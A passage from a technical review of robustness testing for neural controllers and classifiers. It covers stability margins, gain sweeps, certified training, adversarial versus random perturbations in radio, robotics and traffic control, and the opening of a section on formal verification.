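| A combined change that reaches the limit | Gain × 1.23 with 23° of lag | Gain × 1.10 with 5° of lag |
| Disk margin | 0.46 | 0.13 |
| Gains it guarantees | 0.63 to 1.59 | 0.88 to 1.14 |

The extreme loop meets the usual requirements of a 6 dB gain margin and a 45 degree phase margin, but a 10 per cent increase in gain combined with 5 degrees of lag makes it oscillate. Seiler and colleagues warn that automated design can produce such loops, because optimising over a rich class of controllers may improve the separate gain and phase margins while making the combined margin worse. Hand-designed controllers usually had too few adjustable values for this to happen. Neural controllers may have thousands, so the combined test is especially important for them.

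### Several channels

Testing one channel at a time can also be misleading. Seiler and colleagues describe a simplified spinning satellite with two control channels. If only one channel changes, the satellite tolerates any positive gain and up to 90 degrees of phase shift. But a gain of 0.9 on one channel and 1.1 on the other makes it unstable.

If the two gains are 1 + e₁ and 1 + e₂, stability in this model requires

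1 + e₁ + e₂ + 101·e₁·e₂ > 0.

With e₁ = −0.1 and e₂ = 0.1, the left side is −0.01. If both gains change by the same factor, the left side is always positive, so a tester who scaled both channels together would never find the instability. The multi-loop disk margin, which lets the channels vary independently, is 0.0997 and guarantees stability only for gains between 0.905 and 1.105.

### Why a neural controller has many margins

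A neural controller's slope depends on its input, so the gain margin of its loop depends on the operating point, whereas a linear controller has the same slope everywhere and its loop has one margin. Even in a loop with a single state, a ReLU controller can have one slope for positive deviations and another for negative ones. *Training Dynamics and Induced Preconditioning of ReLU Policy Gradient for Scalar LQR* (2026) calculates a stability margin for each slope and uses the smaller one. In its simulations, the smaller margin stayed above zero throughout training.

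Near a steady operating point, a tester can replace the network with its linear approximation and use stability tests for linear control loops. *On the stability analysis of deep neural network representations of an optimal state-feedback* (2018) did this for networks that steer a simulated quadcopter. It calculated the delay at which hovering becomes unstable and found that networks with one hidden layer tolerated considerably longer delays than deeper ones.

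But a margin at hover may not apply during a manoeuvre. *Aggressive Online Control of a Quadrotor via Deep Network Representations of Optimality Principles* (2019) makes this point about its own controller, which had a high margin at hover. As the delay in a simulated manoeuvre rose from 0 to 18 to 36 milliseconds, the controller became increasingly unstable, until it could neither follow its path nor hover at the end.

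The margin also depends on the size of the signal, because motors and valves have limited output. In the example where deviations grow by 20 per cent per step, suppose the controller can change the state by at most 0.5 per step. A deviation of 2.4 shrinks to 2.38 in the first step and eventually disappears. A deviation of 2.6 grows to 2.62 and keeps growing, although the gain margin for small deviations is still 0.2 to 2.2.

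### Training with a guaranteed margin

Junnarkar, Arcak and Seiler (2024), in *Stability Margins of Neural Network Controllers*, build a disk margin into training. Their method repeats these steps:

1. Reinforcement learning changes the weights to increase the reward.
2. A solver looks for a proof that the new controller has the required disk margin. If it finds one, the new weights stay.
3. If not, the solver projects the weights onto the set of controllers it can certify, which means replacing them with nearby weights for which a proof exists.

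The proof is a Lyapunov function, a quantity like energy that cannot increase as the loop runs, under any perturbation within the limits. For each of the network's tanh units, the solver uses only the fact that the output lies between zero and the input. This makes the calculation manageable, but the proof must also hold for many functions that behave worse than tanh. The solver may therefore reject a controller that has the required margin.

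Junnarkar and colleagues tested the method on a simulated cart carrying a flexible rod one metre long. The controller measures the position of the rod's tip and pushes the cart with a force of up to 20 newtons. The reward is higher when the rod and cart are close to their targets and the force is small. They required a disk margin of 0.353, which guarantees that the system stays stable if the gain is multiplied by any factor from 0.70 to 1.43 (about 3 dB either way) or the phase shifts by up to 20 degrees.

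| Controller | Guaranteed disk margin | Average reward (maximum 4,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Two unconstrained networks | None | About 3,000 each |
| Certified network | 0.353 | About 2,250 |
| Certified linear controller | 0.353 | About 1,500 |

The guarantee reduced the network's reward by about a quarter, but the network still did much better than a linear controller with the same guarantee. Each result is an average over three training runs. Junnarkar and colleagues do not report the unconstrained networks' margins, so the comparison does not show how much robustness the guarantee added.

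The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- **Model:** the proof uses a rigid rod, while the simulation uses a flexible one. The margin leaves some room for the difference, but nobody has proved that it is enough.
- **Place of the error:** the perturbation acts on the force. With one sensor, one force and a linear model, a constant gain error in the sensor has the same effect on stability, but this does not extend to separate errors in several sensors.
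- **Bias weights:** the network has none, so that it cannot shift the point where the cart comes to rest.
- **Force limit:** the proof does not include the 20-newton limit. If the network's output is 40 newtons and the cart receives 20, the effective gain is 0.5, which is outside the certified range.

*Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* (Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak, 2026) certifies a neural controller for a simulated pendulum whose motor is barely strong enough to hold it horizontal. The proof accounts for this torque limit and covers gains from 0.75 to 1.25, but only for a bounded region of starting angles and speeds. During training, the method searches for states that violate the stability condition and uses them to correct the controller. After training, a separate program checks the whole region.

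| Method | Certified area (rad²/s) | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix inequalities, original controller | 0.80 | 2 seconds |
| New checking program, same controller | 6.0 | 21 minutes |
| New program, trained certificate | 7.1 | 106 minutes |
| New program, trained certificate and controller | 8.1 | 115 minutes |

Most of the improvement comes from the checking program, since the first two rows describe the same controller. An engineer with a finished controller could therefore get much of the benefit without retraining it.

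### A frequency sweep on real hardware

Hartmann, Stranghöner and Neumann (2025) tested a neural controller on an industrial levitation system, in which 24 magnetic coils keep a plate floating above a tile. The network reads 50 magnetic sensors and the target position and sets the coil currents 4,000 times a second. It learned by imitating the manufacturer's controller.

For the frequency test, Hartmann and colleagues moved the target back and forth as a sine wave, along or around one axis at a time, with an amplitude of 0.5 millimetres or 0.5 degrees and frequencies from 0.1 to 25.6 hertz. They recorded how far the plate moved and how much it lagged. The plate remained stable at every frequency on all six axes. The manufacturer's controller generally had less lag and amplified the movement less, especially for rotation about the vertical axis, though the network did better in a few frequency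 ranges.

This is good evidence that the network can follow moving targets but does not give a gain or phase margin. In a loop where the controller uses only the difference between target and reading, the response to the target also shows how the loop responds to sensor errors. This network receives the target and the sensor readings separately, so it could follow the target smoothly and still be close to instability. To measure the margin, a tester would have to add the sine wave at several amplitudes to the sensor readings or the coil currents.

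Hartmann and colleagues also placed weights of 30, 125 and 325 grams on the plate, and it stayed afloat each time. A heavier plate accelerates less for the same current, so this effectively tests reduced loop gain on real hardware. The test does not show how far the gain can fall before the network fails, because the network never failed, even with the heaviest load, which was near the system's maximum.

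Retraining could change the result. Of three settings for weight decay, which keeps a network's weights small during training, only one produced a controller that reliably followed new paths. A tester should repeat stability tests after every retraining, even if the error on recorded data is unchanged.

### An aircraft observer with altered sensors

Many controllers rely on an observer, a program that estimates the full state of a machine from its sensors. *Learning Provable Neural Network Observer for Uncertain Dynamical Systems* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests neural observers on a model of the X-29, an experimental aircraft. The model has four state variables and five measurements. The measurement matrix C gives the gain from each variable to each measurement, and the matrix A describes how the aircraft moves.

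Wang and colleagues changed both matrices at random, by up to half their overall size, and simulated 20 seconds of flight. A trial succeeded if the aircraft's state stayed within a fixed distance of zero. These are the results of 100 trials per observer at the highest severity:

| Observer | Successful trials | Tracking error in successful trials (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 49% | 0.205 |
| Network with 9 hidden units | 49% | 0.206 |
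| Network with 128 hidden units | 52% | 0.056 |
| Network with 576 hidden units | 56% | 0.012 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that robustness improves markedly with network size. The evidence for fewer failures is weak, because the difference between the success rates of 49 and 56 per cent is about one standard error if the trials are independent. The tracking error falls sharply, but it excludes the 44 to 51 per cent of trials that failed. The largest network failed in 44 trials despite its stability certificate, which applies to the original model and not to the changed versions used in these trials.

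The perturbation also differs considerably from a sensor gain error. The random change is spread evenly over the matrix, but the entries of C differ greatly in size. At the highest severity, a typical entry changes by about 10, which is an error of less than 20 per cent for the three measurements with a gain of 57.3. The first measurement has a gain of 1, so it may end up with the wrong sign, and it also picks up large contributions from the other variables. Multiplying each row of C by a separate factor and leaving A unchanged would be a better test of calibration errors.

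### Running a gain sweep

A tester can measure the margins of a neural controller in simulation without knowing its weights. Shin, He and Tsourdos (2019), in *A Domain-Knowledge-Aided Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach for Flight Control Design*, measured them for an autopilot in which a network sets four gains from the speed, height and angle of attack. They multiplied the command to the fins by a constant k and raised k until the loop became unstable, which gives a gain margin of 20 log₁₀ k. They then removed the multiplier, added a delay Δt to the loop and increased it until the loop oscillated at a frequency f, which gives a phase margin of 360·f·Δt degrees. The margins were above 6 dB and 45 degrees at three heights. They did not test gain and delay together, so the results do not rule out a weakness to combined changes like that of the extreme loop.

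A fuller sweep could follow these steps:

1. Freeze the network, filters, delays and command limits. Choose several operating points and, for each, a small and a large starting deviation.
2. Put a multiplier g on one sensor channel and apply it to the deviation from the operating point: reading = y₀ + g·(y − y₀), where y₀ is the correct reading at that point.
3. Run the loop without noise at g = 1, then raise g in steps of 1 dB (about 12 per cent) until the loop fails. Narrow down the limit by repeatedly testing the midpoint between the last stable gain and the first unstable one.
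4. Return to g = 1 and lower the gain in the same way.
5. Repeat for every sensor and for the command.
6. Change several channels at once, setting each to either g or 1/g in every combination. Two channels have four combinations and ten have 1,024, so with many channels the tester may have to draw combinations at random.
7. Repeat the most damaging combinations with added delay.

Step 2 keeps the operating point fixed so that the sweep measures only stability. A real gain error also introduces a bias, which can move the loop to an operating point with a different margin, so a second sweep should scale the full reading.

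A test of sensor errors should scale the sensor readings, as in step 2, and not only the command, because the two can have different effects in many networks, including the tanh network that controls the cart. The exception is the ReLU networks without bias weights described earlier, where scaling all the inputs has the same effect as scaling the output.

#### Signs of failure

If the gain is too high, the output usually oscillates with growing swings. If the gain is too low to stabilize an unstable machine, the output may move steadily away from the target without oscillating. Both happen slowly when the gain is close to the stability limit, so a short run can look stable. For example, if each step multiplies the deviation by −1.01, the swings take 231 steps to grow tenfold.

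Command limits can hide the instability. Suppose the pressure controller has K = 2.5, above the stability limit, but the valve can change the pressure by at most 0.5 bar per step. The swings then stop growing and continue indefinitely at about a quarter of a bar on each side of the target. A test that checks only for runaway values would pass this controller, although its valve would soon wear out. A better rule is to fail a run if the largest deviation in its last third is no smaller than in its middle third and is more than the plant can tolerate.

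The tester should also record how quickly oscillations die out at each gain. If their amplitude takes 5 steps to halve at the design gain and 50 steps at a gain of 1.3, the stability limit is probably close. The report should give the smallest margin found, along with the operating point, starting deviation and combination of channels at which it occurred. The margin may be smaller under conditions the sweep did not test.

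## How adversarial perturbations differ in purpose, assumptions and size

An adversarial search looks for the most harmful change to an input within a size limit, or for the smallest change that makes a network fail. Its purpose is usually to measure what an attacker could do, whereas tests with noise, gain errors and biases measure how well a network works with an imperfect sensor.

*Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) defines a classifier as adversarially robust at an input if no perturbation within the limit changes its label, so the result is a yes or a no. It defines probabilistic robustness as the probability that the label stays the same under a random perturbation, which gives a number between 0 and 1.

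| | Noise or sensor fault | Adversarial perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| Who or what chooses it | A random generator, or the tester | A search for the most harm |
| Access to the model | Ability to run it | Weights, many trial runs or a substitute network |
| Limit on size | The sensor's known or assumed errors | A cap on total energy or on the change to each value |
| Result | Average error or failure rate | Largest error found, or smallest harmful change |
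| What a pass shows | Failures are rarer than some rate, if the perturbations are realistic | This search found no failure, but another might |
| What a failure shows | Such errors will cause failures in service, at roughly the measured rate | A harmful input exists, but it may never occur by chance |

### How a gradient-based search works

A gradient-based search keeps the weights fixed and changes the input to raise the loss:

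1. Calculate the slope of the loss with respect to every input value.
2. Change the input slightly in the direction that raises the loss fastest.
3. If the total change exceeds the size limit, shrink it to fit.
4. Repeat, typically a few dozen times.

The best direction for a perturbation depends on how the tester measures its size. One common measure is length, the square root of the perturbation's energy (the sum of its squared values). If the limit applies to length, the best first step is along the gradient. If each value may change by at most ε, the best first step moves every value by the full ε, up or down according to the sign of its gradient component. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes only this one step, so it is quick but crude.

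One can also search for the smallest harmful change. Sadeghi and Larsson (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep-Learning Based Radio Signal Classification*, do this for a classifier by calculating a direction towards each wrong class. They use bisection to find the shortest step in each direction that changes the label, then keep the shortest of these steps.

An attacker without access to the network's weights can train a substitute for the same task, search for a harmful perturbation on the substitute and apply it to the real network. This often works because networks trained for the same task tend to be sensitive to input changes in the same directions. But even with full access to the weights, a search can miss the worst perturbation, so only a proof can rule out failures within the size limit.

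### The square root of d

Random noise usually has to be much larger than an adversarial perturbation to cause the same failure. For a linear classifier, this difference follows from the gradient of the margin between the two highest class scores. Let d be the number of inputs, M the margin, and G the length of its gradient with respect to the input.

- A change of length r directly against the gradient lowers the lead by r·G. The smallest harmful change therefore has length r* = M/G.
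- By the noise formula given earlier, independent noise with standard deviation s in every input gives the lead a standard deviation of s·G. To put the label at serious risk, this must be about as large as M, so s must be about M/G, which equals r*.
- Noise with standard deviation s in each of d inputs has a total length of about s·√d.

Only one of the d directions affects the lead, and random noise puts on average 1/d of its energy into that direction. The noise must therefore have about √d times the norm of the smallest harmful change.

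The length of the noise relative to the smallest harmful change depends on the failure rate. When s equals r*, the label changes in 16 per cent of draws, and the noise is √d times as long as the smallest harmful change. For a failure rate of 1 per cent, s is 0.43·r*, and the ratio falls to 0.43·√d.

A radio classifier that receives 128 I/Q samples has 256 inputs, because each sample contains two numbers. The square root of 256 is 16, so noise needs 16 times the amplitude of the smallest harmful change, or 24 dB more power, to become a serious risk. If that change is 34 dB below the signal, the noise must reach about 10 dB below the signal.

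#### Curved boundaries

Neural networks are not linear, so the boundary between two classes can bend. In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) proved that the square-root rule still holds approximately if the boundary is flat enough. They also covered cases between noise and a full attack, in which the search is limited to combinations of m randomly chosen directions. The smallest harmful change it can find is about √(d/m) times as long as r*. Random noise corresponds to m = 1 and a full attack to m = d.

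Their curvature condition for two classes is

κ·r* ≤ 0.2·m ÷ (ζ·d).

Here κ is 1 divided by the radius of the largest ball that touches the boundary from either side without crossing it, measured where the boundary bends most sharply. The number ζ depends on m and on the required confidence. When m is in the hundreds or more, ζ is close to 1, and if m is also 1 per cent of d, the ball's radius must be at least about 500 times the distance to the boundary. For a single random direction and a confidence of 80 per cent, ζ is about 1,090, so the proof covers only boundaries that are almost flat.

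The rule seems to hold in more cases than the proof covers. Fawzi and colleagues measured the ratio on four image classifiers, with m between d/100 and d/4, and the averages were within 10 per cent of √(d/m). They could not measure the curvature directly, but two-dimensional slices through the decision boundaries looked nearly flat, except where three classes met.

The results for small m matter in practice because an attacker seldom controls the whole input. An attacker limited to 16 random directions out of 256 needs a perturbation only 4 times as long as r*, whereas noise must be about 16 times as long. Restricting an attacker to a small part of the input space therefore gives less protection than one might expect.

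### When an ordinary fault is the worst case

The square-root rule assumes that noise has no preferred direction, but sensor faults often have one. For the average of 16 readings, all the slopes are equal, so the gradient points towards an equal change in every reading. An ordinary constant bias produces this change, so it is exactly as harmful as the worst attack of the same energy.

The table compares four perturbations of the 16 readings, each with a length of 0.6 bar. A bias of 0.15 bar has this length because √16 × 0.15 = 0.6. The figures for noise are standard deviations.

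| Perturbation | Change in the average of 16 readings | Change in the difference of the last two |
|---|---|---|
| Constant offset of 0.15 bar | 0.15 bar | 0 |
| White noise of 0.15 bar | 0.04 bar | 0.21 bar |
| Spike of 0.6 bar in the latest reading | 0.04 bar | 0.60 bar |
| Worst case | 0.15 bar | 0.85 bar |

For the difference filter, the worst perturbation raises the latest reading by 0.42 bar and lowers the previous one by the same amount. A single spike does 71 per cent as much harm. For each filter, one common fault reaches or comes close to the worst case, and a test using only white noise would miss it.

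A tester who has the gradient doesn't need a search to find a fault's effect as a share of the worst case. This share is the inner product of the gradient and the fault, divided by the product of their lengths. For a bias, it is 1 in the averaging filter and 0 in the difference filter.

Classifiers can have the same weakness. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015), which contains an earlier form of the square-root result, describes small images with either a vertical or a horizontal line. Every pixel is brighter by a small amount *a* in the vertical images and darker by *a* in the horizontal ones. A linear classifier that adds up the pixels gets every image right, but it responds only to brightness. The smallest change that fools it is an offset of *a* in every pixel, which a slightly wrong camera exposure could produce. Fooling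 a classifier that responds to the direction of the line would take a far larger change. The singing detectors described earlier relied on loudness in much the same way.

### Adversarial perturbations of radio signals

Attacks and noise are easy to compare in radio, because engineers already measure both by their power relative to the signal. Sadeghi and Larsson tested a convolutional network on simulated signals of 128 I/Q samples each, covering 11 modulation types. They made one perturbation for all signals by finding the direction that the gradients of a sample of signals had most in common. At 10 dB below the signal's power, this perturbation halved the network's accuracy, while Gaussian noise of the same power reduced it much less.

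The attacker did not need to know the network's weights or the exact timing. A perturbation computed from a substitute network was about as effective as one computed from the real network, even after a random shift in time.

Flowers, Buehrer and Headley (2019) measured the gap between adversarial perturbations and Gaussian noise in *Evaluating Adversarial Evasion Attacks in the Context of Wireless Communications*, using a similar network and the same data. A single-step FGSM perturbation 10 dB below the signal pushed accuracy below the 9 per cent expected from random guessing. Gaussian noise needed 8 dB more power to do the same.

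A gap of 8 dB is a factor of 2.5 in amplitude, far less than the factor of 16 calculated for a linear classifier. One likely reason is that FGSM changes every value by the same amount, including values that hardly matter, so its perturbation is larger than necessary. The perturbation also had the same power for every signal, although signals differ greatly in how much they tolerate. In two examples from Flowers and colleagues, one signal changed its label when the perturbation was about 30 dB below it, and the other only when the perturbation was about 15 dB below. The square-root rule describes the smallest harmful change for a single signal, so it predicts the gap in average accuracy poorly.

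The length of the input still mattered. Flowers and colleagues trained three copies of the network on signals of 128, 256 and 512 samples. Without an attack, the longest input gave the best accuracy because it gave the network more evidence. With a perturbation less than 15 dB below the signal, the order reversed and the shortest input was best, because a longer input also gives the attacker more values to change.

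#### Real transmissions

In *Real-time Over-the-air Adversarial Perturbations for Digital Communications Deep Neural Networks*, Sandler, Relich and colleagues (2022) sent perturbed signals between two radios up to 16 feet apart. They compared the attack with two controls, Gaussian noise of the same magnitude and the attack's own values in random order. The shuffled version is an especially good control because it has exactly the same energy and distribution of values as the attack. The attack reduced accuracy substantially and neither control reduced it much, so the harm came from the perturbation's pattern rather than its power.

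The attack still worked when transmitted over the air, and accuracy changed by less than 1 per cent between the shortest and longest distances. However, the conditions were favourable, because a cable synchronised the radios' clocks and so removed carrier offset. Sandler and colleagues also had to allow for random phase shifts when they made the perturbations, which otherwise did not work over a real channel. In simulation, strong noise added after the attack cancelled the effect of perturbations that were not tailored to a particular signal.

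#### Errors that noise cannot produce

An adversarial perturbation can make nearly all of a classifier's answers wrong, whereas noise can at worst reduce it to guessing. In *Adversarial Attack and Defense for LoRa Device Identification and Authentication*, Sagduyu and Erpek (2024) used recorded signals from LoRa devices, which send small amounts of data over long distances. They trained networks to tell two transmitters apart, with 32 I/Q samples as input. The convolutional network identified 91 per cent of signals correctly, but it got 98.7 per cent wrong under an FGSM perturbation 3 dB below the signal. Gaussian noise caused no major drop in accuracy.

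This perturbation was large, with half the power of the signal. It also depended on the target. A perturbation made for a different task, detecting imitation signals, produced 56 per cent errors, close to the rate expected from guessing.

Sagduyu and Erpek then trained the network on perturbed signals, and the attack's success rate fell to 0.3 per cent. The retrained network still misclassified 4 per cent of unperturbed signals, so it was oddly more accurate under attack. The network may have learned to recognise the FGSM pattern, which depends on the true class and so reveals it. Sagduyu and Erpek warn that the defence may not work against other attacks, and checking this would require a test with a different search method.

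Zhang, Lambotharan and colleagues (2024), in *Countermeasures Against Adversarial Examples in Radio Signal Classification*, fed such a network clean, noisy and attacked signals, with equal amounts of noise and attack, and compared the values in each layer. The difference between clean and attacked signals grew from layer to layer, and by the last layer it was much larger than the difference between clean and noisy signals. This suggests a practical defence in which a second classifier examines the last layer's values and rejects signals that do not clearly fit any class. The drawback is that the defence also rejects some clean signals that the system would have classified correctly, and the team set the threshold so that it rejected 10 per cent of them.

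### Adversarial observations in controllers

In a feedback loop, an attacker can choose a new perturbation at every step, and the effects build up. Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, tested this on a small robot car driving around an indoor track. A separate network compresses the camera image into 128 numbers, which the controller receives along with the car's speed and turning rate.

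The attack uses only recordings of normal driving and practice runs in a similar environment. The attacker uses this data to train a substitute controller, a model of how the car moves, and a function that estimates how unsafe a state is. At each step, a gradient search through all three finds the perturbation that should lead to the least safe next state.

| Perturbation | Limit per value | Runs that left the track |
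|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 of 20 |
| Random | 0.1 | 0 of 5 |
| Attack through the substitute | 0.1 | 17 of 19 |
| Random, matched in size and energy | 0.2 | 0 of 9 |
| Attack with the real controller's gradients | 0.2 | 9 of 9 |

Nine random runs without a failure are weak evidence of safety, because they show with 95 per cent confidence only that the failure rate is below 28 per cent. The attack changes the compressed numbers directly, so an attacker would have to break into the car's software. Fan and colleagues did not try to fool the camera itself.

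Random perturbations did substantial harm in simulation. The table gives the average number of unsafe time steps per run, out of 300. Each input value could change by up to 0.1, and the attack used the real controller's gradients.

| Task | No perturbation | Random | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car, circle | 0.7 | 39.1 | 100.7 |
| Car, straight run | 0.1 | 34.0 | 70.2 |
| Drone, circle | 0.0 | 11.7 | 68.8 |
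| Drone, straight run | 0.0 | 128.8 | 267.1 |

If perturbations of this size were realistic, an engineer would reject all four controllers on the random test alone. When the attack relied on its substitute, random perturbations did more harm than the attack in 3 of 15 combinations of task and size. A search with a poor substitute is therefore not a worst-case test, and testers should always run random perturbations of the same size alongside it.

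The reward, the usual performance score, also did not reflect the danger. On the drone's straight run, stronger attacks raised the average cost from 8.7 to 256 and the reward from 829 to 964. Part of the cost came from breaking the speed limit, so faster flying may explain both increases.

#### False reports to a traffic light

Some attackers can disrupt a controller by sending it false reports, without breaking into any system. *A Minimally Informed Black-Box Fake-Report Attack on DRL Traffic-Signal Control* (2026) studies a simulated traffic light whose controller uses reports of approaching vehicles. Reporting twenty false vehicles raised the average wait from 5.3 to 27.2 seconds.

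That attacker saw only the reports from one approach road. A substitute trained on them matched 79 per cent of the real controller's decisions, compared with 99 per cent for a substitute trained on all the reports. The two attacks still did almost the same damage, because a rough copy of the controller is enough to find which direction of perturbation does harm.

Even under attack, the learned controller did better than a light on a fixed timer, whose average wait was 38.9 seconds. A city might reasonably keep the learned controller but limit how much it relies on unverified reports.

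### The case against worst-case tests

If nobody can reach the sensor, an adversarial perturbation may be too unlikely to matter in practice. For the linear classifier with 256 inputs, white noise twice as long as the smallest harmful change has a standard deviation of r*/8 in each input. The label then changes only when the noise along the gradient exceeds eight standard deviations, which has a probability of about 6 in 10 million billion. A receiver that classified a million such signals every second would make this error about once in 50 years, but an adversarial test with the same energy limit would change the label of every signal.

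*Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (Zhao, 2025) argues that worst-case tests are often unnecessary in environments without attackers. Safety engineers need to keep the risk below an acceptable level, which is seldom zero, and they work with failure rates, such as failures per hour or per demand. They can use a measured failure probability in a calculation for the whole system, including its backups, but cannot use the size of the smallest harmful change in this way.

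Many adversarial inputs may also be impossible in practice. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, studied an artificial image task with a known correct answer for every possible image. When they allowed only perturbations that led to images the task could produce, adversarial errors fell by 90 per cent. The remaining errors were mostly close to the true boundary between classes, where people also find the images hard to classify.

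Designing for the worst case can also reduce a network's performance in normal operation. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *PRBench* that adversarial training improved robustness to both attacks and random perturbations but lowered clean accuracy. Methods aimed at random perturbations kept clean accuracy high but gave less protection against attacks. The training methods that best protected Fan and colleagues' controllers against attacks could also lower the reward, in one case from 1,137 to 553 on the drone's straight run. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) therefore proposes training networks to withstand most perturbations within the limit instead of all of them.

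### The case for worst-case tests

Random tests can miss failures that lie very close to normal inputs. In *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers* (2023), Sutton, Zhou and colleagues first searched for a small harmful change to each image, then tried 2,000 random perturbations of it. The table shows how many of the vulnerable test images changed their label under at least one random perturbation, as medians over many two-class tasks.

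| Maximum length relative to the attack | Small colour photographs | Clothing | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 0.17% | 0.09% | 0.36% |
| 5 times | 2.6% | 13.4% | 5.1% |
| 10 times | 40.6% | 57.4% | 36.1% |

About 90 per cent of the photographs were vulnerable to an attack, but random perturbations twice as long caused failures in almost none of them. For larger photographs with 150,528 inputs, even random perturbations ten times as long as the attack caused failures in only 1.4 to 2.5 per cent. Sutton and colleagues prove that, near a flat boundary, the chance of a random perturbation causing a failure shrinks exponentially as the number of inputs grows.

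These networks were nevertheless less robust to random perturbations than a linear classifier would be. The small photographs have 3,072 inputs. For a linear classifier with that many inputs, the chance that any of 2,000 random draws at ten times the smallest harmful length would change the label is about 3 in 100,000. The actual figure was 40.6 per cent. Either the searches often missed smaller harmful changes, or the boundaries bend towards the images. In both cases, a tester who relied on the square-root rule would be too confident.

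A worst-case limit also does not require knowing the distribution of the noise. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* points out that the true distribution of perturbations is often unknown. A failure probability calculated for white noise can be badly wrong if the real sensor has a bias. If no perturbation within a limit causes a failure, no noise, bias or spike within that limit does either. This matters even without an attacker, because the averaging filter's worst perturbation is a common calibration error.

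*Get Global Guarantees* (2025) adds that no finite number of samples can prove that a failure probability is below a limit. This is true of every component that engineers test by sampling, and they have long worked with limits that hold with, say, 95 per cent confidence. The objection is stronger when the sampled noise differs from the noise in service, because drawing more samples cannot correct the difference.

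However, covering every perturbation within a length limit requires a larger distance to the decision boundary than covering random noise alone. White noise with standard deviation s on 256 inputs typically has a length of about 16s, so the limit must be about 16s to include it. A linear classifier withstands every perturbation within this limit only if the input is at least that far from the boundary. A distance of 4.75s is enough to keep the failure rate under the noise itself below one in a million. The extra distance protects against biases and attacks, and is unnecessary if neither can occur.

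### Whether errors in noise reveal worst-case errors

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, argue that both tests measure the same weakness. For a linear classifier, the failure rate in noise fixes the distance to the nearest error:

distance = σ·z(μ),

where σ is the noise's standard deviation, μ is the failure rate and z(μ) is the number of standard deviations that a bell curve exceeds with probability μ. For a failure rate of 1 per cent, z is 2.33. With σ = 0.1, the nearest error is therefore at a distance of 0.23. In an image with 3,072 values, the noise itself has a length of 5.54, so the nearest error is 24 times closer than a typical noisy image.

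Ford and colleagues compared this formula with several image networks and found that most test images lay close to the predicted line. Ordinary failure rates in noise therefore explain the nearby adversarial errors. Training with noise and adversarial training each reduced failures in noise and increased the distance to the nearest error, although noise training had more effect on the failures and adversarial training had more effect on the distance.

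Part of the argument holds for any classifier. If the failure rate μ under Gaussian noise is below one half, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality implies that at least half of all noisy inputs lie within σ·z(μ) of an error. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and z(μ) is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability μ. A flat decision boundary reaches this limit. Reducing the failure rate from 1 in 100 to 1 in a million raises z only from 2.33 to 4.75, so a 10,000-fold reduction in failures roughly doubles the limit.

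The theorem implies that a classifier that fails in noise has errors near the noisy inputs. Rare failures do not prove that errors are far away, because the classifier could misclassify a thin region close to a clean input that random noise would almost never reach.

Sutton and colleagues also dispute the practical conclusion. In their experiments, training with even large random perturbations did not make networks much less vulnerable to attacks and lowered their accuracy considerably. They recommend adversarial training instead. They describe an exception, in which typical inputs lie ever closer to the boundary as the input dimension grows. Random perturbations then reveal errors easily, but such a classifier would be too fragile to use.

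In the task Kindermans and Staats studied, ordinary errors were close to the true boundary, while adversarial errors occurred almost everywhere, which suggests two different weaknesses. But training with Gaussian noise removed most of the adversarial errors far from the boundary, as Ford and colleagues would expect.

The link looks weaker for controllers. Fan and colleagues tested versions of the car controller trained with random noise or adversarial perturbations. Under random perturbations, their costs on the circle were between 0.1 and 15, compared with 48 for the original controller. Under attack, their costs were 65 to 72, compared with 97. On the drone's straight run, the noise-trained controller did much worse under attack than the original, with a cost of 259 compared with 66. Each figure comes from a single trained controller, so chance in training may explain some of the difference,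 but a good result in noise did not guarantee a good result under attack. Resistance to attacks does not guarantee resistance to faults either. In SensorFault-Bench, adversarial training helped against altered values but not against missing data.

### Choosing between the tests

Whether a system needs an adversarial test depends mainly on whether someone could alter its input on purpose. Anyone with a transmitter can send a signal to a radio receiver, and a traffic light that accepts reports from vehicles will also receive false ones, so both need the test. The size limit should reflect what an attacker can do, such as how much power they can get to the receiver or how many false reports they can send. Flowers and colleagues consider direct access to the classifier's input useful for finding the worst case but less realistic, since the attacker would have to compromise the receiver. It makes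 sense to test with full access first, then repeat the test with a substitute network and the noise, delay and frequency errors of a real channel.

For a wired pressure sensor inside a locked plant, random noise and prescribed faults should come first, because they give a failure rate that the owner can use. A worst-case search is still worthwhile if it covers only faults that the sensor could have. The tester can search over the gain, bias, starting time and duration of a fault within the data sheet's limits, while keeping its shape fixed. This takes few runs because only four values vary, and every failure it finds could happen in service.

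When a fault's effect varies widely between noise draws, the average error can be small even if some draws produce large errors. Zhao describes measures between the average and the worst case, such as the average error over the worst 5 per cent of draws. These suit systems in which an occasional large error is harmful but a single extreme draw should not determine the test result.

Any adversarial test should also include a shuffled copy of the perturbation and random noise of the same energy. If all three degrade performance by similar amounts, the network is sensitive to noise in general, and a better sensor or a filter may help. If only the adversarial perturbation degrades performance, a filter designed for random noise may do little, and restricting access to the input becomes more important.

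## Proving that no perturbation in a given set breaks the model

A test with 30,000 noise draws and no failures limits the failure rate to about 1 in 10,000, but it cannot rule failures out. Formal verification can do so by proving mathematically that a property holds for every input in a stated set, for example that a flow estimate stays within 0.5 litres per minute of the true value. The tester gives the network, the set and the property to a program called a solver, which either returns a proof or a counterexample (an input in the set that violates the property) or reaches its time limit without an answer.

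The computing time needed for a proof can grow very quickly with the size of the network and the number of inputs that vary. The tester must also define the set of perturbations exactly. The proof usually covers only the network, because solvers cannot analyse most of the software that prepares its inputs.

### Bounding a two-neuron network

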